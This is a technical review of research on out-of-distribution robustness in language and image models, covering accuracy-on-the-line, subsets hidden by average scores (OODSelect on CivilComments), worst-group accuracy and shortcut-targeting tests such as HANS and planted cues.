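*GLUE-X* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested 21 language models on 15 OOD datasets covering eight tasks, including sentiment, paraphrase and inference. Accuracy fell by about 20% on average, and ID and OOD performance were linearly related in most of the text classification cases. The main results give average ID and OOD scores for 19 models. The two averages have a correlation of 0.96 and rank 156 of the 171 pairs of models in the same order (Kendall's τ = 0.83).

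One of the 15 datasets is HANS, the challenge set for the word-overlap shortcut. It is one of two OOD sets for one of the eight tasks, so if the two sets count equally, a model could lose 16 points on HANS while its average drops by only one point. OOD accuracy can even fall as in-distribution accuracy rises on whole subsets of a test set, without this being visible in the average.

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*, argued that earlier OOD sets were too easy. A model they trained on Amazon reviews scored 90.9% on other Amazon reviews and 92.7% on film reviews from IMDb, a supposedly OOD set. Their own benchmark, BOSS, has 20 datasets for five tasks, one ID and three OOD for each. They selected the OOD sets for coming from different sources, differing in meaning from the ID set and causing large drops in accuracy. They then varied the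 models' size, training time, training data and number of trainable parameters, and found several patterns:

- In sentiment analysis, in recognizing names, and in most of toxicity detection, OOD performance rose in a straight line with ID performance.
- In question answering, it rose slowly at first and then faster after a turning point.
- In natural language inference, it mostly fell at first and then rose, in a V shape.
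- For one pair of toxicity datasets, it fell all the way.

Yuan and colleagues suggest that spurious features explain the last three. For example, a question-answering model might first learn spurious features that help only on SQuAD, and later learn the task itself. This is plausible, but they inferred it from the shape of the curves and did not measure how much the models relied on shortcuts.

The shapes have other possible causes. The turning point in question answering appears on ordinary axes, where a line that is straight on probit axes can look bent. With a = 1 and b = −1.5, models scoring 50%, 80% and 93% ID would score about 7%, 25% and 49% OOD. The first 30-point gain in ID accuracy comes with a 19-point gain OOD, and the next 13-point gain comes with 24, without any change in what the models are learning. The bend that Awadalla and colleagues found on DROP is harder to explain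 this way, because they used a scale much like the probit. The V shape in inference is clearest on ANLI, where accuracy stayed between about 28% and 38%. Guessing among three answers gives about 33%, so much of the V could be small movements around chance.

The falling line is the most direct sign of a shortcut in BOSS, since the OOD set, AdvCivil, consists of toxic and harmless comments altered to fool a classifier. But the two sets may also differ in the share of comments that are toxic. T0-3B scored 10.6% on the ID set and 80.9% on AdvCivil, while LLaMA-7B, prompted with examples, scored 89.7% and 20.2%. The two models' scores add up to about 100% on each set, as they would if T0-3B labeled nearly everything toxic and LLaMA-7B almost nothing. If so, any change that makes a model label fewer comments toxic will raise its ID score and lower its OOD score, whether or not the model uses a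 shortcut.

### Inverse lines and how choosing models hides them

Large comparisons rarely find that out-of-distribution accuracy falls as in-distribution accuracy rises, although this is possible in theory. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) argue that this is partly because of how researchers choose the models. They used the Camelyon17 tissue images and took ten networks that differed only in their random seed. For each network, they retrained the last layer with ten more seeds, for between one and ten passes through the data, which made 1,000 classifiers. They also trained sets of 24 classifiers with a penalty that pushed the classifiers in each set to rely on different features.

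Within most of the ten networks, further training raised ID accuracy slightly and lowered OOD accuracy. The pattern was clearer among the classifiers trained to differ, whose OOD accuracy rose with ID accuracy up to a point and then fell. But when Teney and colleagues kept only the ordinary classifiers trained for ten passes over the training data and plotted all ten networks together, the inverse pattern disappeared. The points formed a vertical line, with similar ID accuracy and widely varying OOD accuracy. An earlier large study had reported the same result.

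Choosing models by ID score can hide an inverse line too, because developers usually keep the version with the highest ID score and discard the others. Suppose three teams build review classifiers that judge opinions with 70%, 80% and 90% accuracy, and each team tries versions that give punctuation more or less weight. If exclamation marks agree with the right answer in 90% of the training reviews, as before, all three teams will keep the version that makes full use of them. On an OOD set where exclamation marks agree with the right answer only half the time, the graded model of the two cues gives these results:

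| Accuracy from opinion alone | ID accuracy of the version kept | OOD accuracy of the version kept | OOD accuracy without punctuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 91.7% | 57.9% | 70% |
| 80% | 93.7% | 67.8% | 80% |
| 90% | 96.5% | 81.8% | 90% |

Among the models that the teams kept, OOD accuracy rises with ID accuracy, and the line is almost perfectly straight on the probit scale. All of these models rely on the shortcut, which lowers their accuracy by 8 to 12 points. Because the test set is well-specified, the accuracies should not form a tight rising line when the discarded models, which held the evidence of the shortcut, are included.

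Teney and colleagues found inverse patterns to some extent in four of five further datasets. In one of these, WildTime-arXiv, which contains text from research papers, the training stage with the best ID score often did not have the best OOD score. They also found an inverse pattern in another group's published results for three natural language inference benchmarks with severe shifts. That group's question-answering experiments, which had milder shifts, showed a positive correlation. The evidence for inverse patterns is therefore thinner for language than for images, but it includes natural language inference, a task with well-documented shortcuts.

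### Noisy labels

Mislabeled training data can also reverse the relationship between ID and OOD accuracy. Sanyal et al. trained more than 400 models on satellite images in which the region of the world was a spurious feature, and added label noise to the training images with a probability of 0.5. Among models that fitted the noisy training labels perfectly, OOD accuracy fell as ID accuracy rose. OOD accuracy rose with ID accuracy among models trained on clean labels, even though the spurious feature was still present. It also rose, but less steeply, when early stopping or other limits kept models from fitting all the noisy labels.

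To fit a wrong label, a model has to use details that set that one example apart, and many of those details are irrelevant to the task. Each has little effect on ID data, but a shift that changes many of them at once can overwhelm the features that matter. The bound that Sanyal et al. proved for linear classifiers shows how this adds up. Suppose a classifier uses k irrelevant features, with weights between τ and M in size. Let γ measure how strongly the shift pushes against those weights on average, let σ measure the shift's random spread, and let C be the largest margin by which the classifier gets an example right. If C is at most τγk and the features shift independently, the probability that the shift turns a right answer into a wrong one is at least 1 − e^(−Γ), where

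Γ = k(τγ − C/k)² / (2σ²M²)

For example, if τ, M and σ are 1, γ is 0.5 and C is 10, the probability is at least 12% with 25 irrelevant features and over 99.9% with 100. In the linear simulations, more training data always improved ID accuracy, but it lowered OOD accuracy if some labels were wrong, because a larger dataset with the same error rate contains more wrong labels to memorize.

These experiments used images, and the noise in the satellite data was extreme. In a second experiment, on colored digits, out-of-distribution accuracy still rose with in-distribution accuracy when noise was low. The experiments show that the two can rise together even when the data contains a spurious feature, but they don't show how often noisy labels reverse this trend for language models.

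### Forecasting without labels

Fitting the line normally requires correct answers for the OOD data, which are expensive to collect. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) showed how to estimate the line without them, using how often two models give the same answer, called their agreement. Whenever ID and OOD accuracy formed a line, ID and OOD agreement across pairs of neural networks did too, with almost the same slope and intercept.

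A developer can therefore run several models on unlabeled OOD data, fit a line to their agreement, and use it to predict each model's OOD accuracy from its ID accuracy. On eight image datasets where accuracy was on the line, the best version of this method had an average error between 0.3 and 3.9 percentage points. The error was about 5 points on Camelyon17 and the wildlife photographs. Agreement did not form a good line on those two datasets, so a developer would have had some warning that the predictions might be less accurate.

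*Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) extends the method to pretrained models. Fine-tuned copies of the same pretrained model tend to make the same mistakes, because fine-tuning changes the model only lightly. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 and OPT models 450 times in all, varying the order of the training data, the selection of training data, or the random starting values of the final layer. Only varying the starting values made the agreement line match the accuracy line. Forecasts for SQuAD models on Reddit passages were then off by 3.5% on average, compared with 9.6% when only the data order varied and 13.9% when only the data selection varied.

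Combining fine-tuned GPT, OPT and Llama models also worked well. The average error was between 1.6% and 6.6% on the four SQuAD test sets from 2020, and under 3% for models trained on MNLI and tested on SNLI, another inference dataset. The method was unreliable for pretrained image and language models used without fine-tuning. The researchers excluded datasets where agreement didn't closely follow a straight line, so these errors apply only to datasets where it did.

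Shared mistakes are also why the method could miss a shortcut. It works only if models make different mistakes, and a shortcut that many models use makes their mistakes more alike. For example, if a group of classifiers all look only for exclamation marks, they agree on every review, ID and OOD, so their agreement doesn't reveal any loss of accuracy. If they score 90% ID, the method would predict 90% OOD, but they would score 50% on reviews where exclamation marks are uninformative. Real models are rarely this uniform, and Baek and colleagues' results suggest that agreement usually falls along with accuracy.

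### Large language models

Recent studies of large language models often compare loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text, instead of accuracy. Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, trained 108 models on a large text collection called the Pile. Loss on a separate collection of programming code followed loss on the Pile almost linearly. But once they fine-tuned the models on Python code, pretraining loss no longer reliably predicted the result. The models were tiny by current standards, with at most 75 million parameters, not counting those that represent words.

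Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) reported in *LLMs on the Line* that the line a model falls on depends mainly on its pretraining data. Model size, training settings and even a different architecture had little effect. A line fitted to models with one set of pretraining data may therefore predict poorly for models with another. The GPT, OPT and Llama models in the agreement study shared a line, but the researchers suspected this was because their pretraining data were similar.

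With today's models, it can also be unclear which test is in-distribution, and rankings may differ for reasons unrelated to shortcuts. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) compared model rankings on GSM8K and MathQA, two sets of math problems. The rankings differed considerably when the models were tested directly, but became much more alike when every model was first adapted to each task with reinforcement learning, without a separate training set. Much of the disagreement apparently came from how familiar each model already was with the task.

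## Re-analysis of existing test sets: failures hidden by the average

Suppose an OOD test set has two parts. In the first, which contains 90% of the examples, a spurious feature agrees with the right answer 95% of the time. In the second, which contains the other 10%, it agrees only 10% of the time. A model that relies on this feature alone has an average accuracy of 86.5% (0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 10%), despite scoring 10% on the second part. That average is higher than that of a model that uses only stable features and is right 80% of the time on both parts. The shortcut model would have the higher average until the second part made up about 18% of the test set.

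Comparing many models doesn't reveal the failure either, as long as each model gets a single average score. Suppose the feature agrees with the right answer in 95% of ID cases, and that some models use the shortcut on a random half of the examples and the stable features on the rest:

| How often the model uses the shortcut | ID accuracy | Accuracy on the whole OOD set | Accuracy on the remaining tenth |
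|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Half the time | 87.5% | 83.3% | 45% |
| Always | 95% | 86.5% | 10% |

Accuracy on the whole OOD set rises with ID accuracy even while accuracy on a tenth of the examples falls sharply. Anyone who knew which examples these were could score them separately. Salaudeen and colleagues' paper on aggregation introduced OODSelect, a way to search for such examples without knowing what the spurious feature is.

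### How OODSelect searches

The researchers train many varied models on the same ID data and measure each model's ID accuracy. They then record which models get each OOD example right, and use this record to search for the subset of OOD examples on which accuracy correlates most negatively with ID accuracy.

For example, three models with ID accuracies of 70%, 80% and 90% might be tested on eight OOD examples. On six of the examples, the models get two, four and six right, respectively. On the other two, they get two, one and zero right. Accuracy over all eight examples rises with ID accuracy, from 50% to 62.5% to 75%, even though accuracy on those two examples falls from 100% to 50% to 0%.

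A real test set has far too many possible subsets to try them all. OODSelect instead gives each example a weight between 0 and 1, and adjusts the weights in small steps to minimize

r(ID accuracy, accuracy on the weighted examples) + λ · (S − sum of the weights)²

Here r is the Pearson correlation across models, with accuracies on the probit scale. S is the number of examples the researchers want in the subset, and λ sets the penalty for missing that number. The weights end up close to 0 or 1, so they pick out a subset. The researchers repeat the search for many values of S. There may be no subset of any size with a negative correlation, for instance if the models with higher ID accuracy do better on every kind of OOD example.

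Among thousands of examples, the better models will have failed on some by chance, and a search will find those examples. Salaudeen and colleagues therefore used 60% of the models to choose the subset, 20% to choose the search's settings, and the last 20% to compute the correlations they report.

### Nearly half of the comments

The study's only language dataset is CivilComments, in which a model labels comments as toxic or not. The comments come from a collection of 2 million that readers posted on independent news sites, according to Stanford HAI. The suspected spurious feature is the mention of an identity, such as a religion or a race. If comments that mention Muslims are often toxic in the training data, a model may learn to treat the word "Muslim" as a sign of toxicity. The ID and OOD sets differ in which identities the comments tend to mention.

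Salaudeen and colleagues trained 710 models on this task, from versions of BERT to the smallest GPT-2. Across all 52,823 OOD comments, the correlation between ID and OOD accuracy was 0.98. They counted a subset as having an inverse line if its correlation was −0.3 or lower. The largest such subset they found had 25,000 comments, or 47% of the set, and a correlation of −0.96. The next size they tried was 50,000, where the correlation was back to 0.98, so the largest inverse subset could be anywhere between those two sizes.

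| Comments in the subset | Chosen by OODSelect | Chosen at random | Most often misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −0.93 | 0.82 | 0.00 |
| 5,000 | −0.98 | 0.95 | 0.00 |
| 7,500 | −0.98 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| 25,000 | −0.96 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 50,000 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

So despite the overall correlation of 0.98, the models with higher ID accuracy tended to do worse on nearly half of the comments.

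A correlation doesn't measure the size of the loss, so the same −0.96 could describe a difference of two points between the best and worst models or a difference of forty. A large subset also doesn't necessarily contain many failures. In the example with three models, adding two comments that all three get right to the two awkward ones changes the scores to 100%, 75% and 50%. The scores still fall in a perfectly straight line, but the subset has doubled in size without containing any more failures. Many of the 25,000 comments could be similarly easy.

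Chest X-rays had an even larger subset on which the correlation was negative. The task was to decide whether an image shows any abnormality, with ID images from four datasets and OOD images from a fifth. Across 1,800 models, the correlation was 0.86 on all 71,433 OOD images but −0.60 on a subset of 55,000 (77%). (A table in the paper's appendix gives 0.85 and −0.46 for the same comparison.) According to MIT EECS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, models with better overall diagnoses did worse on patients with pleural conditions, which affect the lining of the lungs, or with an enlarged heart or central chest cavity. A hospital with many such patients could therefore choose the wrong model if it picked the one with the best average.

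### What the controls rule out

Luck is unlikely to explain the result, because the correlations come from models that weren't used to choose the subset, and the correlation stayed positive on random subsets of the comments of every size. A few extreme models don't explain it either. Spearman's rank correlation was −0.73 on the 25,000 comments, so the order of the models does tend to reverse, though less consistently than a correlation of −0.96 would suggest.

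The models might also share a design quirk. To check this, Salaudeen and colleagues split them by architecture family, so that no type of network was used both to choose the subset and to test it. This changed the strength of the correlations but not the conclusion, as in their chest X-ray example.

The comparison with the most misclassified examples tests whether OODSelect only finds hard examples. For the comments, the correlation on these examples was 0.00 at every set size up to 5,000, by both Pearson's and Spearman's measures, probably because no model got any of them right and so the models didn't differ. At 7,500 comments, the correlation was 0.95. Hard comments alone therefore don't produce the inverse correlation. The X-ray result is less clear, because the correlation on the 7,500 most misclassified images was −0.44.

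Choosing images that are unlike the training data isn't enough to make OOD accuracy fall as ID accuracy rises, either. When the researchers picked the OOD images that a separate vision model placed furthest from the ID images, the correlations were often positive and never as negative as those OODSelect found.

The most serious objection is still unresolved, which is that OODSelect may find disagreements about labels instead of shortcuts. Suppose the annotators of the ID data treat sarcasm as harmless and the annotators of the OOD data treat it as toxic. A model that labels 95% of sarcastic comments harmless will score 5% on the sarcastic OOD comments, and a weaker model that labels 70% of them harmless will score 30%. The model that fits the training labels better does worse on these comments because it has learned the ID annotators' definition of toxicity, not because it has used a shortcut.

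Testing held-out models or new architectures can't rule out that OODSelect picks examples with disputed or mistaken labels. These models learned from the same training labels, so their predictions will differ from the OOD labels in the same way. Salaudeen and colleagues also compare the selected examples with hard ones, as evidence that OODSelect doesn't confuse spurious correlations with general difficulty, such as uniform label noise. This comparison doesn't help much either, because the search can pick examples with such labels and leave out the merely hard ones.

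The objection is more serious for some datasets than for others. The researchers point out that the X-ray datasets had different annotation guidelines, so ID and OOD labels could plausibly disagree there. The comments all come from one collection, so a change of guidelines is less likely, but annotators could still have judged comments about one group more strictly than comments about another.

The proportion of toxic comments could also matter, as it might for AdvCivil. If the subset has a higher proportion of toxic comments than the ID data, models that rarely predict toxicity could produce the inverse line even if their predictions didn't depend on identities. Salaudeen and colleagues could check the equivalent proportion for the X-rays, where 39% of the images in the subset showed no abnormality, against 38% in the full set. They also found that the subset differed from the full set in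 the patients' sex and race and in how often support devices were visible, all of which could be spurious features. They give no comparable breakdown for the comments.

A direct check would be to have people relabel a sample of the selected comments without seeing the original labels. If their labels mostly matched the originals, and the better models' errors were concentrated where the mention of an identity pointed to the wrong answer, a shortcut would be the likely cause. Without such a check, the CivilComments result is strong evidence that the average hides a systematic failure, but weaker evidence that a shortcut causes it. Salaudeen and colleagues also softened the claim in their abstract. They wrote in the preprint that the positive correlation "is often" an artifact of aggregation, and changed this to "can be" in the published version.

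### Why vision-language models didn't show the reversal

Salaudeen and colleagues also tested vision-language models on the image subsets. These models learn from pictures paired with text and can classify images without further training on the task. Their accuracy on the selected examples no longer fell as ID accuracy rose. The lowest correlations between the two were 0.94 for the X-rays and 0.62 to 1.00 for the other image datasets.

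The researchers warn against taking this result as evidence that newer models are robust. These models weren't explicitly trained on the ID data, so both the "ID" images and the selected ones may have been out-of-distribution for them. But many of the datasets are public, and if they were in the models' training data, both sets were in-distribution. Either way, the comparison no longer tests a shift from in-distribution to out-of-distribution data. A vision-language model could also have learned shortcuts from other data that these subsets don't expose.

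The result is weak evidence against the objection about labels. If the selected images mostly had plainly wrong labels, better vision-language models should have scored lower on them too. The evidence is weak because a subset may contain many images that all the trained models get right but only the better vision-language models do. The result also can't rule out a difference in annotation conventions, because a model that never saw the ID labels never learned their convention.

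The study has no such experiment for text. Its language result covers models fine-tuned on the comments. For a large language model that is only prompted, it would again be unclear which data count as in-distribution.

### The audit of benchmark datasets

The audit in which Salaudeen and colleagues found accuracy on the line in most leading OOD datasets drew on DomainBed and WILDS, two widely used collections of benchmarks. The OODSelect experiments used the standard splits of several datasets from the same collections, and they show both how strong the lines are and how much lies beneath them:

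| Dataset | OOD data | Correlation on the full OOD set | Share of the set in the largest inverse subset found |
|---|---|---|---|
| CivilComments | Comments with a different mix of identities | 0.98 | 47% |
| Camelyon17 | Tissue images from hospital 4 | 0.99 | 27% |
| Camelyon17 | Tissue images from hospital 5 | 0.80 | 41% |
| VLCS | Photographs from another collection | 0.95 | 30% |
| Terra Incognita | Wildlife photographs from another location | 0.89 | 25% |
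| PACS | Sketches instead of photographs and paintings | 0.81 | 6% |

The strength of the correlation between ID and OOD accuracy is a poor guide to the size of the inverse subset. PACS and hospital 5 have nearly the same overall correlation, but the inverse subset makes up 6% of PACS and 41% of hospital 5. The correlation for hospital 5 is also less useful than it looks, because Spearman's correlation is only 0.48, so ID accuracy often puts two models in the wrong order.

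According to the audit, ordinary training often gives the highest OOD accuracy on many popular benchmarks, ahead of methods designed to resist spurious correlations. Either these methods don't work, or the test sets are misspecified, and models score higher on them by relying on the cues that the methods train them to ignore.

The audit recommends preferring benchmarks without accuracy on the line. It lists the few it classes as well-specified and suggests building new ones around natural interventions, which are events outside the researchers' control, such as a pandemic, that change the data. OODSelect offers a less drastic remedy for existing datasets. Part of a test set can be well-specified even if the whole is misspecified, and developers can score their models on that part separately.

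Finding that part takes many models. The researchers estimated that the correlation settled only after about 610 models for Camelyon17 and 1,010 for VLCS. They have released the subsets they found, so others needn't repeat the work. But the vision-language results cast doubt on whether a subset chosen with one kind of model will expose the failures of another.

The audit also applied its framework to CivilComments. According to Stanford HAI, it found that spurious correlations are a concern in text as well as in images. With a correlation of 0.98, average accuracy does not reveal this problem.

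### Scoring CivilComments by its worst group

Worst-group accuracy is accuracy on the subgroup of test examples where the model does worst. For CivilComments, researchers commonly group comments by the identity they mention and their label, which gives 16 groups from eight identities and two labels. One group, for example, is non-toxic comments that mention Muslims. A model that treats the word "Muslim" as a sign of toxicity will do badly on that group, even if its average accuracy is high.

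In the version of the data described in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025), the largest group has 31,282 of the 148,304 training comments and the smallest has 1,003. If the test set has the same proportions, a model could get every comment in the smallest group wrong and lose only 0.7 points of average accuracy.

Training methods can rank differently on average accuracy and worst-group accuracy. Wizwand's *Toxicity Detection on CivilComments (test)*, a 2026 compilation of published results, lists nine methods. Ordinary training has the second-highest average accuracy (85.4%) but the third-lowest worst-group accuracy (63.2%). Across all nine methods the two rankings agree moderately (Kendall's τ = 0.44), but this depends on one method that is first on both measures and another that is last on both. Among the other seven, τ is 0.05, so average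 accuracy is almost no help in choosing the method with the best worst-group accuracy. These figures are second-hand and cover few methods. Most of the methods were designed to improve worst-group accuracy even if the average falls somewhat, so models trained in ordinary ways might show closer agreement.

Researchers now often report both the average and the worst-group score, as *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) does for CivilComments and three image datasets. But the worst-group score is much noisier than the average. If the smallest group has about 490 test comments, a score of 63% has a margin of error of about four points either way, and five of the nine methods in the compilation are within three points of one another.

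Picking the lowest of 16 scores also exaggerates the problem. If a model were truly 85% accurate on every group, and each group had 500 comments, its worst group would score about 82% on average by chance. A difference of about 3 points can't account for the 22-point gap under ordinary training.

A real gap between groups may have nothing to do with identity terms. A model that rarely labels anything toxic will do badly on toxic comments about every group. A low score on non-toxic comments that mention one identity, together with a high score on toxic ones that mention it, is better evidence of the shortcut. Equal scores don't prove that a model behaves well, either. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) shows that equal performance across subgroups is an unreliable measure of fairness when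 the data represent the population accurately but reflect real-world disparities.

Worst-group accuracy also depends on someone having labeled the right groups. If a toxicity classifier relied on exclamation marks, and people used them equally often when writing about each identity, no identity would have an unusually high error rate. OODSelect needs no group labels, so it could in principle find the comments that the classifier gets wrong, but someone would still have to read them to work out that punctuation was the cause.

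## Controlled tests built around known shortcuts

Unlike OODSelect, controlled tests start with a suspected cause. Researchers choose a spurious feature, write or edit test items so that the feature disappears or points to the wrong answer, and check whether the model's accuracy changes. This can reveal a shortcut even in a model with a high average score on ordinary OOD data.

### Four ways to isolate a cue

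The best-known challenge set for language models is HANS, introduced in *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019). It tests for three heuristics that a model trained on MNLI might learn instead of inference. The lexical overlap heuristic, the broadest, is to answer "entailment" whenever every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise, which fails on the example of the doctors and the lawyer. The subsequence heuristic is to accept any unbroken stretch of the premise, so "The nurse behind the pilots slept" would wrongly count as entailing "The pilots slept". The constituent heuristic, the narrowest, is to accept any complete phrase or clause in the premise, so "If the train was late, the clerk waited" would wrongly count as entailing "The train was late".

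In 2019, models trained on MNLI did very poorly on HANS, including BERT, then one of the best language models. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) trained BERT and RoBERTa, a similar model with more pretraining, on MNLI. BERT scored about 52% on HANS and RoBERTa about 74%. HANS has two equally common answers, so a model that always follows the overlap rule scores 50%, the same as a model that guesses. Scoring the two answers separately tells these models apart, because the rule gets every true entailment right and everything else wrong, while guessing gets about half of each right.

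Test items that target a known shortcut are hard to write without making them sound odd. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* notes that, in an earlier test, Naik and colleagues lowered the word overlap in MNLI items by adding "and true is true" to the hypothesis. A model could fail on such an item just because the sentence is odd. HANS uses new sentence pairs instead of altering existing ones.

In 2020, Gardner and colleagues proposed contrast sets, which pair an ordinary test item with a slightly edited version that has a different right answer. For example, "Definitely worth the watch!" becomes "Definitely not worth the watch!" A classifier that looks only for exclamation marks labels both reviews positive, so it gets one review in each pair right but never both. A classifier that is right 95% of the time when the mark helps and 60% when it misleads would have an average accuracy of 77.5%, but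 it would get both reviews right in only 55% to 60% of pairs.

A partial-input test removes the part of an item that a person would need to answer it. In natural language inference, that usually means hiding the premise. Nobody can tell whether "The clerk never opened the window" follows from an unseen premise, so accuracy should be about 33% when the three answers are equally common. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) trained a simple classifier on the words of MNLI hypotheses alone, and it reached 54.3%. On ANLI, a dataset whose writers tried to fool strong models, the same method reached 42% to 43%.

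A high partial-input score shows that a test set is partly solvable from the cue, but a model that sees the whole item may not use the cue. The score can also come from what the model already knows. On BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, five language models kept 64% to 89% of their above-chance performance on yes/no questions when tested without the passages that contain the evidence. A classifier trained on the wording of the questions did no better than always giving the more common answer, so Talman and Chatzikyriakidis think the models most likely already knew the biology.

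In the remaining design, researchers plant a cue in the training data and attach it to a different label in the test data. For example, they might add exclamation marks to all the positive reviews in training, then to negative reviews in the test. They know exactly how well the cue predicted the label in that training data, and can train a second model without the cue for comparison.

### Sentence patterns tied to a subject

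In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) planted a cue in sentence grammar. They took 17 kinds of facts from Wikipedia, such as a place's country or a film's genre, and gave each kind its own sequence of parts of speech. Facts about countries, for example, took the form "Paris is generally understood to have a fundamental association with France". They fine-tuned three sizes of OLMo-2 on 21,606 such examples, then tested whether the models could still complete a fact when the sentence followed the pattern of a different kind.

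The table gives the share of correct completions for the instruction-tuned models, first with the subject's own pattern and then with another subject's.

| Model size | Original wording | Words replaced by antonyms | Words replaced by random ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 93% → 42% | 90% → 41% | 24% → 25% |
| 7 billion | 92% → 51% | 90% → 49% | 22% → 27% |
| 13 billion | 94% → 40% | 93% → 56% | 13% → 24% |

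Accuracy fell by 41 to 54 percentage points when only the pattern changed, and the largest model did no better than the smallest. Replacing words with antonyms had little effect as long as the pattern stayed the same, so the models' answers depended little on what the sentence meant. But accuracy dropped to 24% or less with random words in the same sequence of parts of speech, so the models didn't rely on that sequence alone.

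The neutral wording also makes some questions ambiguous. "Marie Curie has a fundamental association with" could continue with a country, an occupation or an award, and the pattern may be the only sign of which one is scored as correct. Changing the pattern then removes information needed to answer. The experiment shows that the models learned to link patterns with subjects, but it may exaggerate how often that link would cause errors on clear questions.

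Shaib and colleagues also tested released models on tasks from FlanV2, a training collection that fits each dataset into a fixed set of prompt wordings. They counted a wording as familiar for an item if the model answered correctly with it, and as unfamiliar otherwise. Then they replaced words in the prompts with synonyms. When classifying the sentiment of tweets, OLMo-2-7B scored 85% with familiar wordings and 48% with unfamiliar ones. GPT-4o scored 69% and 36%, while Llama-4-Maverick scored 33% with both.

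Part of this gap comes from how Shaib and colleagues sorted the wordings. If a model answers correctly with one wording and wrongly with another, for whatever reason, it will probably do the same with close copies of each. The result shows that some models are sensitive to wording, but it is weak evidence that those models learned to link wordings with subjects. The researchers could confirm only for OLMo-2-7B that the training data included these tasks, and they call their GPT-4o and Llama 4 results speculative. They didn't test reasoning models.

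### Familiar items with words removed

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested eight large language models in November 2026. They removed whole classes of words from MNLI and ANLI items. Without nouns, the premise "The clerk opened the window before lunch" becomes "The opened the before", and the hypothesis "The clerk never opened the window" becomes "The never opened the". Most of the content is gone, but "never" still suggests a contradiction.

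They measured how much of its above-chance performance a model kept:

share kept = (accuracy on damaged items − chance) / (accuracy on intact items − chance)

A model that falls from 90% to 65% on a task with three equally common answers keeps 56% of its above-chance accuracy. Damaged text also pushes some models towards a single answer. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same answer to 87% of MNLI items with the nouns removed. The researchers corrected for this where they could by subtracting each answer's average score, which raised the share DeepSeek kept from 22% to 49%.

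The seven models that answered directly and an older fine-tuned RoBERTa kept 36% to 72% on MNLI but only 14% to 29% on ANLI. Grok 4.7, which reasons before it answers, kept 43% on MNLI and 38% on ANLI.

Models might do well on damaged MNLI items because they memorized the originals during pretraining, or because cues such as "never" remain. To separate these explanations, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis collected 368 new items based on Wikipedia text written after September 1, 2026. For 168 items, two other language models wrote hypotheses in the style of MNLI. For another 148, the same two models were told to avoid MNLI's best-known cues. The remaining 52 items pair sentences from different versions of Wikipedia articles. Volunteers labeled the items without seeing the intended answers. Each cell below gives the figure for MNLI-style items first, then the figure for items written to avoid the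 cues.

| Model | Accuracy on intact items | Share kept without nouns | Share kept with only nouns and verbs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 100.0% / 97.3% | 72% / 47% | 49% / 71% |
| OLMo 3 32B | 99.4% / 98.0% | 75% / 57% | 50% / 62% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 98.2% / 94.6% | 73% / 54% | 59% / 74% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 98.8% / 98.0% | 54% / 45% | 50% / 68% |
| GPT-4o | 98.2% / 94.6% | 60% / 51% | 56% / 69% |
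| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 99.4% / 96.6% | 53% / 49% | 46% / 70% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 98.2% / 93.2% | 52% / 37% | 42% / 68% |
| Grok 4.7 | 98.2% / 93.9% | 50% / 42% | not tested |

When nouns were removed, all eight models kept more of their performance on the MNLI-style items, which they can't have memorized. When everything except nouns and verbs was removed, including words like "never", the advantage reversed in all seven models tested. Cues in the small words can explain this pattern, but memorization can't.

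The first column matters more to someone who wants to use these models. On intact items, they scored only 0.8 to 5 points lower without the cues. They can exploit MNLI's cues when they have little other information, but they rarely need them. The study doesn't measure how much accuracy the models lose when a shortcut misleads them, because the cue-free items weren't designed to make a cue point to the wrong answer. The cue-free hypotheses are also longer, so the two styles differ in more than their cues. Most items had only one human label.

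### An irrelevant label that makes an agent search

A shortcut can also affect the steps a model takes to reach an answer. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with 7 billion parameters, to answer questions using web search and a Python interpreter. Half of the 1,000 training questions were factual questions, which search helps answer, and half were math problems, which Python helps solve. In one run, every factual question began with a meaningless source label, WEB_INDEX_742. The researchers then put the label on math problems.

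On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, the label raised the rate of search calls from 0.9% to 40.1%. On harder problems, the rate rose from 2.7% to 22.6%. Yet accuracy on GSM8K was 83.0% with the label and 84.4% without it. A benchmark that scored only final answers would have shown almost none of this change in search behavior, whether or not its questions were OOD.

The same method failed to plant a link between code-like cues and Python. The researchers added cues such as a notebook header or the tag "CODE" to the math problems in training, then put the same cues in factual questions. On one set of factual questions, the notebook header lowered the rate of Python calls by 0.3 points and the tag raised it by 0.7. A third cue, the usual first line of a Python script, raised the rate by 5.2 points, but it also raised it by 4.1 points in a model trained without any planted cue.

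Yang and colleagues suggest that an agent picks up a cue for a tool only after it has learned to use that tool well. During training, accuracy rose from about 45% to 75% on factual questions but stayed between 45% and 50% on math. To test whether the code-like cues were too weak, they added them to factual questions instead, where the agent did learn to search. Search calls on math problems then rose by at most 3.5 points. An agent therefore seems to pick up a cue only if it has learned to use the tool well and the cue's meaning fits the tool.

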